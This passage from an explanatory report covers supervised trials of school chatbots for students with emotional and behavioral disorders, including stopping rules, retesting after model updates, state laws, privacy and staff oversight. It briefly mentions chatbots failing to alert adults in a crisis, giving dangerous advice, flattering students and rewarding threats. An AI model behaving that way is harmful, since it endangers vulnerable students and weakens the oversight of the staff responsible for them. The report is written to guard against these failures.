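| Taught skills without the tool | Break requests by card or speech when the laptop is closed | An adult may be prompting him |
| Contact with adults | Conversations that the student starts with staff | He may be talking more because he is in more trouble |

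The skills measure is the best way to tell whether a student has learned a skill or depends on the tool. If Sam asks for breaks politely only when the chatbot is open, he will go back to making threats when it is unavailable. Satisfaction is still worth asking about, since a student who hates a tool won't use it, but it should be reported separately from these results.

### When to stop, and when to test again

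Medical researchers routinely decide in advance what would end a trial, because people who have invested months in a treatment tend to find excuses for bad results. Schools could do the same. These rules for Sam's trial are a proposal:

- Stop the same day if the chatbot gives him information about hurting himself or others, or fails to alert an adult in a crisis.
- Pause and review if staff restrain or seclude him, or if anyone is injured, during or soon after a session.
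- Pause if he makes more threats than on his worst baseline day for three days in a row.

Sam's worst baseline day had four threats, so the third rule would apply after three days with five or more. If the chatbot made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 56 chance that three particular days would each be worse than all five baseline days. A false alarm at some point in a longer trial is more likely, but an unnecessary pause does little harm if the card still works. Requiring three days also keeps one bad morning from ending the trial.

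A trial result applies to the version of the software that the students used. The vendor should keep the version fixed during a trial, or at least announce every change. Otherwise, evaluators could mistake the effect of an update in week 3 for the effect of taking the chatbot away.

Newer versions are not reliably safer. In tests by Mock and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest failure rate of all 18 chatbots when they had no added instructions, but the older Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest rate with the teenage safety prompt. Changing the hidden instructions can matter as much as changing the model, so either change should prompt a retest. Some app makers already retest after changes. For example, KORA describes how Pebble switched model providers after seeing its results, revised its instructions, and ran the benchmark again.

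After each announced update, the school or vendor should rerun the full set of scripts, including the 300 crises, because clean results from the old version don't show that the new one is safe. To catch unannounced changes, a school could run the same 50 scripts every week. If an update caused a failure in 10% of conversations, this check would almost certainly catch it in the first week. It would miss a 1% failure about 60% of the time, so staff would still need to read real conversations and ask students what has changed.

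## Which decisions must stay with people, and who supervises the tool?

Even a tool that passes every test will sometimes mishandle a conversation, so a school needs people who can step in. It must also decide which jobs the software should never do. Several states have partly decided this by law, and Nevada's rules for schools are the most detailed.

### Nevada's rules for schools

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has barred public schools since July 1, 2025, from using AI to perform the mental health duties of a school counselor, psychologist or social worker. Staff can still use it for administrative support, such as scheduling or organizing notes about a student. The law also bars companies from offering Nevadans AI that they have specifically programmed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care, which it defines to include treating "emotional or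 behavioral disorders". Companies that break this rule can be penalized up to $15,000 per violation, but the part about schools sets no fine.

On April 8, 2026, Nevada's state superintendent, Victor Wakefield, sent districts a memo on applying the law. The Nevada Department of Education's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Specialized Instructional Support Personnel* (2026) gives three examples of uses the law allows and three of uses it prohibits.

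| Staff may use AI for | Staff may not use AI for |
|---|---|
| Scheduling appointments with parents or students | Sentiment analysis, such as deciding whether a student's journal entries are "angry" or "depressed" |
| Turning recorded notes into text, if someone checks the result | Risk prediction, such as scoring a student's likelihood of self-harm |
| Summarizing a long meeting as a list of actions | Therapeutic content, such as generating a response or advice for a student |

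Each district must keep a registry of the AI tools it allows for administrative support and be able to show an auditor how it decided to allow each one. An employee who notices bias or errors must report them to the district's IT administrators immediately. Licensed professionals remain legally responsible for any AI-generated report or note.

The registry is the weakest part of the memo. Legislators told the department to create a way to examine the accuracy and efficacy of AI tools. The department assigned that work to districts and did not describe a test of accuracy, so a tool could enter a registry because it protects data well, even if its summaries are often wrong.

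The memo also leaves it unclear whether some tools for students with EBD are lawful. Sam's break button probably is, because passing on a request isn't counseling. A Nevada school would struggle to defend a chatbot like Jordan, which Dayton used to get students to talk about their emotions. Using AI for BIPs is harder to classify. A school psychologist who has AI format her own decisions is doing paperwork, but one who asks it what staff should do after a threat may be delegating part of a behavioral health service.

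### Illinois, Colorado and other states

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, regulates therapy in general but would probably cover a licensed social worker who counsels Sam at school. She couldn't let AI detect his emotions or communicate with him therapeutically, including by offering reassurance or empathy when he is distressed. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.

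The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) allows a chatbot to take part in therapy only if the professional takes part at the same time. Reading the log afterwards doesn't count. The law exempts tools for journaling, mood monitoring or breathing exercises, provided they don't diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly disclose that they can't replace clinical care.

| Use of AI | Nevada public schools | Illinois licensed professionals | Colorado psychotherapy providers |
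|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling a student | No | No | Only with the professional taking part live |
| Inferring emotions | No, under the memo | No | No specific ban |
| Drafting a treatment plan | Unclear | Yes, if the professional reviews and approves it | Yes, if the professional reviews and approves it |

Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee's law narrowly targets AI systems that pose as qualified mental health professionals. A 2025 Utah law instead requires mental health chatbots to tell users that they are not human, and it restricts the sharing of users' information (DLA Piper, 2025).

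A proposed Texas rule for behavior analysts is the most relevant to writing BIPs. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), the rule would bar analysts from using AI as the sole basis for an assessment or treatment. If the AI suggested a restrictive or punishment-based procedure, the analyst would have to consider less intrusive alternatives and record the reasons for the decision. This would be a sensible rule for any school, since a busy reader could easily miss a line in a draft BIP that sends Sam to an empty room.

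California's law protects school jobs instead of regulating therapy. From January 1, 2027, public school employees and contractors must be "natural persons", and CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026) lists counselors, psychologists and social workers among the staff covered. EdSource's *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students* (2026) reports that the original bill would also have stopped schools from requiring staff to use education technology, but legislators cut it back over concerns about how it would work. A school with a human counselor could therefore still give that counselor's students a chatbot.

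### Do the bans deny useful help?

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, criticizes the state's law in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*. It cites a randomized trial at Dartmouth in which people who used a therapy chatbot reported large improvements in their symptoms and felt about as close to it as people feel to human therapists. It also objects that legislators heard repeatedly from social workers but not from the scientists who develop such tools. When a lobbyist for Nevada's school boards suggested an exception for federally recognized products, the bill's sponsor called it "not friendly" and the committee dropped it.

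The Dartmouth trial compared adults who used a chatbot with adults on a waiting list, so it can't show that a school chatbot would help a 12-year-old who threatens his classmates. But the critics are right that a ban can do harm where no counselor is available, because a student who can't use a supervised tool at school may confide in an unsupervised one at home. Nevada's act also has no exception for research, whereas Colorado lets professionals test AI if a research ethics board oversees the work. Without such studies, legislators will have no better evidence when they next consider the ban.

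State Senator Angela Taylor worried that AI might improve within six months while legislators waited two years to revisit the subject. The act partly addresses this concern because it lets school staff use AI as the education department's policy allows. The department could permit a carefully supervised trial by school counselors without a new law, although its current memo doesn't allow one.

### Decisions to keep with people

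Therapy laws cover only some of the decisions that can harm a student with EBD. A school should also keep these with people:

- What function a behavior serves, and what goes into the BIP
- Whether a student is in danger or dangerous, and whether to restrain him, send him home or call the police
- Whether his conduct was a manifestation of his disability, and what discipline follows
- Whether to start, continue or stop using the tool

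A mistake in any of these decisions can put a student in danger or make him lose his place in class, and each depends on facts that the software probably doesn't have. Williams Mullen (2026) reports that Virginia will write guidance limiting the use of AI for high-stakes decisions in schools generally, and that school boards must adopt policies consistent with it.

If a principal's only evidence is a risk score, the software has in effect made the decision, even if she is the one who clicks "approve." She should be able to explain the decision to the student's mother without mentioning the score.

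### Privacy law when a tool asks about feelings

Congress passed the three main federal privacy laws for students long before schools had these chatbots. The Educating All Learners Alliance explains that the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets parents see their child's education records, request corrections and control disclosure. Schools don't need written permission to share records with school officials who have a legitimate educational interest. A vendor can qualify as a school official if it does work that the school would otherwise do itself and the school controls how the vendor uses the data.

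A saved chat log that identifies Sam is very probably an education record, so his mother could ask to read it. Notes a counselor keeps as a memory aid are exempt if she shares them only with a temporary substitute, but a log on a vendor's server is unlikely to qualify.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies that direct online services to children under 13 or know they are collecting a child's personal information. Under federal guidance, a school can consent for parents if the company uses the data only for education. Amended rules, which most companies had to follow by April 22, 2026, forbid keeping children's data indefinitely and treat voiceprints as personal information. They also require separate parental consent before a company discloses the data to others, unless the service can't work without the disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission said sharing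 data to train AI would need this consent. Sam will lose COPPA's protection for new data when he turns 13, so his district should write the same limits into its contract for students of every age.

The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) covers surveys about sensitive subjects, including psychological problems that could embarrass a student or their family. Schools must notify parents and let them opt their child in or out, according to MOREnet's *Case Studies in AI* (2025). Schools need prior written consent if they require the student to take part and the survey is part of a program funded by the Education Department. In most other cases, notice and a chance to opt out are enough.

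No published ruling appears to have decided whether a chatbot's questions count as a survey. The consent rule applies to any "survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals the protected information, and this wording is broad enough to include some chatbots:

- A daily check-in that asks every student to rate their sadness from 1 to 5 is very probably a survey, even if a chatbot asks the question.
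- A writing tutor that asks about Sam's essay is probably not conducting one, even if he replies that he hates his life.
- Jordan falls in between. It didn't ask students how they felt, but it graded replies that the district hoped would reveal their emotions.

The purpose of the questions should matter more than their format. A school that uses a tool designed to draw out feelings should assume that PPRA applies, show parents sample questions and offer another activity to students who opt out. These duties add to any notice or consent that IDEA requires.

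### Can students have a private place to talk?

EdSurge's *Students’ AI Chats Reveal Their Largest Stressors* (2025) reports that school officials often didn't know that students who confided in a chatbot were suffering, and that these students worry about whether adults will take them seriously. Laird and colleagues found that 60% of students with an IEP or 504 plan were concerned about student privacy, compared with 42% of other students.

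Schools should decide in advance how much of a student's conversations with the tool each adult can see. These students could stop talking openly if adults read everything, but staff could miss a student in danger if they read nothing. Sam's teacher might see only how long he used the tool. A named adult would see the relevant messages after an alert, and the behavior specialist would read a small random sample of conversations each month. The school should explain all of this to Sam before his first session.

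A school still can't promise Sam secrecy, because his mother may have a right to the log and hackers may steal it. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 23% of teachers said their school had had a large-scale data breach in 2024–25. Deleting routine conversations after 30 days would limit the damage, but the school would need to keep any connected with an incident, a legal dispute or a parent's pending request. If Sam needs somewhere more private to talk, he should have regular time with a counselor, who can explain what she would have to report.

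### Who does what

No study appears to have tested a supervision routine for AI tools used by students with EBD. The routine here is a proposal for Sam's chatbot for breaks and writing.

| Who | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Behavior specialist | Sets the tool's limits from the BIP: pass on every break request, give hints, never write the essay, and send complaints about classmates to an adult |
| Named adult, with a backup | Answers break requests within two minutes and crisis alerts within five |
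| Person on call at night and on holidays | Answers crisis alerts within 15 minutes; if nobody has this job, the tool closes |
| IEP team, including Sam's parents | Reviews sampled logs alongside behavior records each month, and decides whether to continue |

Any of these people should be able to stop the tool immediately, but restarting it should require a team decision. If stopping it also required a team decision, an aide who saw a dangerous reply on Friday afternoon might have to wait until a meeting on Tuesday.

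Supervision at night matters because schools are closed most of the time. If a school is open 180 days a year for seven hours a day, staff are present for about 14% of the year. Some counselors already cover evenings. In Putnam County, Florida, middle school counselor Brittani Phillips receives alerts from a therapy platform that students use outside school hours. After one "severe" alert about an eighth grader, she spent the evening on the phone with the student's mother. The student got help because Phillips checked her phone. A district that relies on such work should pay for it and arrange cover for the counselor's vacations.

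Closing the tool when nobody is available to receive an alert is safer than leaving it open, but a student who is used to talking to it at midnight may turn to another chatbot. The closing screen should therefore show when the tool will reopen and how to reach a crisis line, and staff should tell students the hours in advance.

Schools should record incidents in enough detail to learn from them. Incidents should include dangerous advice, a handoff to staff that no one answered, a reply that helped a student get something by making a threat, and an outage of any feature in the student's behavior intervention plan. The report should give the messages, the software version, the time of the alert, who responded and what the student did next. Parents should normally get it the same day, unless telling them would endanger the student, and the vendor should get a version without the student's name.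 Nevada's rule that staff report errors to IT is a start, but an IT office can't tell whether a polite reply rewarded a threat. District leaders should also question a count of zero incidents, because many schools have failed to report restraints.

### How supervision fails

Too many alerts can make staff stop reading them carefully. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle sent 1,200 alerts in ten months, or roughly six per school day, and about four of those six were false alarms. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides were reasonable, but people who dismiss warnings all day can also dismiss a serious one. A school can help by sending only crises and break requests to the named adult's phone and putting everything else in a daily summary.

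Absence is a simpler problem. If the named adult misses one school day in ten, Sam has no cover on about 18 days a year. A backup with the same attendance would cut this to about two days if their absences are unrelated, but a staff training day could take both away at once. Contact details can also go out of date, as the family's lawyers say happened in Emma's case. A test alert every Monday would probably reveal outdated details within a week.

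Staff can also trust the software too much. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from clinical decision software made an incorrect decision 26% more likely. The participants were mostly health professionals, so the figure may not apply to school aides. Laird and colleagues report that only 17% of teachers had received guidance on checking AI systems, and 11% had learned how to respond when a student's AI use seemed to be harming their well-being.

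The absence of an alert can also mislead staff. An aide who sees Sam tapping his pencil may leave him alone because his screen shows no warning. She could note how he seems before she looks at the screen, so that she still uses her own judgment. The specialist could also slip a scripted bad reply into the monthly sample to check whether reviewers notice it.

### England's standards as a buying guide

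A district can prevent some of these failures when it buys a tool. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), updated on January 19, sets out what products used in England's schools should do. The standards are guidance, though some of them overlap with legal duties. Several would work well as contract terms for students with EBD:

- The supplier confirms the safeguarding lead's contact details before activation, keeps them current and sends high-risk alerts within an agreed time.
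- The product gives hints first and shows a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt.
- It doesn't flatter students, claim that they can trust it, or try to draw out their feelings.
- It detects signs of distress, such as heavy use at night or refusal to end a session, and directs the student to human help.
- It has time limits that students can't bypass.
- The supplier tests each new version for safety before release.

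The second of these would make it harder for Sam to escape writing by having the chatbot do it. Jordan would probably fail several of the standards, since it has a name and a personality and invites personal conversation. The standards allow role-play only for a limited time and with a clear teaching purpose.

Two of the standards need changes for these students. Under the first, the product should end a session when it reaches its hard limit and block further use until an adult resets it. A sudden cutoff could set off the outburst that the tool was meant to prevent, so Sam needs a warning, and his break button must keep working. The second calls for "non-validating" language in response to distress. If suppliers read this as barring a chatbot from acknowledging Sam's anger, its replies will seem cold, so the contract should allow the chatbot to acknowledge his anger without taking his side.

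American districts can't copy the whole list either. England expects products to look for negative emotion in students' language, while Nevada tells school mental health staff not to use AI for sentiment analysis. A Nevada district would need legal advice before turning that feature on.

Davies (2026) reports in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that students helped shape the standards, and suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet them. A district should therefore ask the supplier for test results and a demonstration that includes sending a live alert to the person who will handle alerts.

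### Asking the student, and planning for the tool to go

Sam is too young to give legal consent, but he can give or refuse assent (his own agreement). An adult he likes could tell him: "This program can help you start writing and tell Ms. Lee you need a break. It saves what you type. If you write about hurting yourself or someone else, Ms. Lee will read it." He should be able to say no without losing his breaks or his place in the lesson. Repeatedly closing the laptop may also mean no, or it could be another way to avoid the essay. Staff can find out which by offering the same task on paper.

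The plan should also state how staff will fade the tool, meaning reduce its use as Sam learns to manage without it. For example, after two weeks with no more than one threat a week, staff could close the chatbot in one writing lesson out of five, then in two, and so on. If threats return, they go back a step. Fading suits a tool that teaches a skill, but it would be wrong for dictation software that a student needs in order to write.

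From the first day, Sam needs an offline way to ask for a break, because the laptop will sometimes fail. A paper card will do, as long as it gets him a break as fast as the chatbot does. Staff could practice with the laptop closed once a week, sometimes with a substitute teacher, who is least likely to know what the card means.
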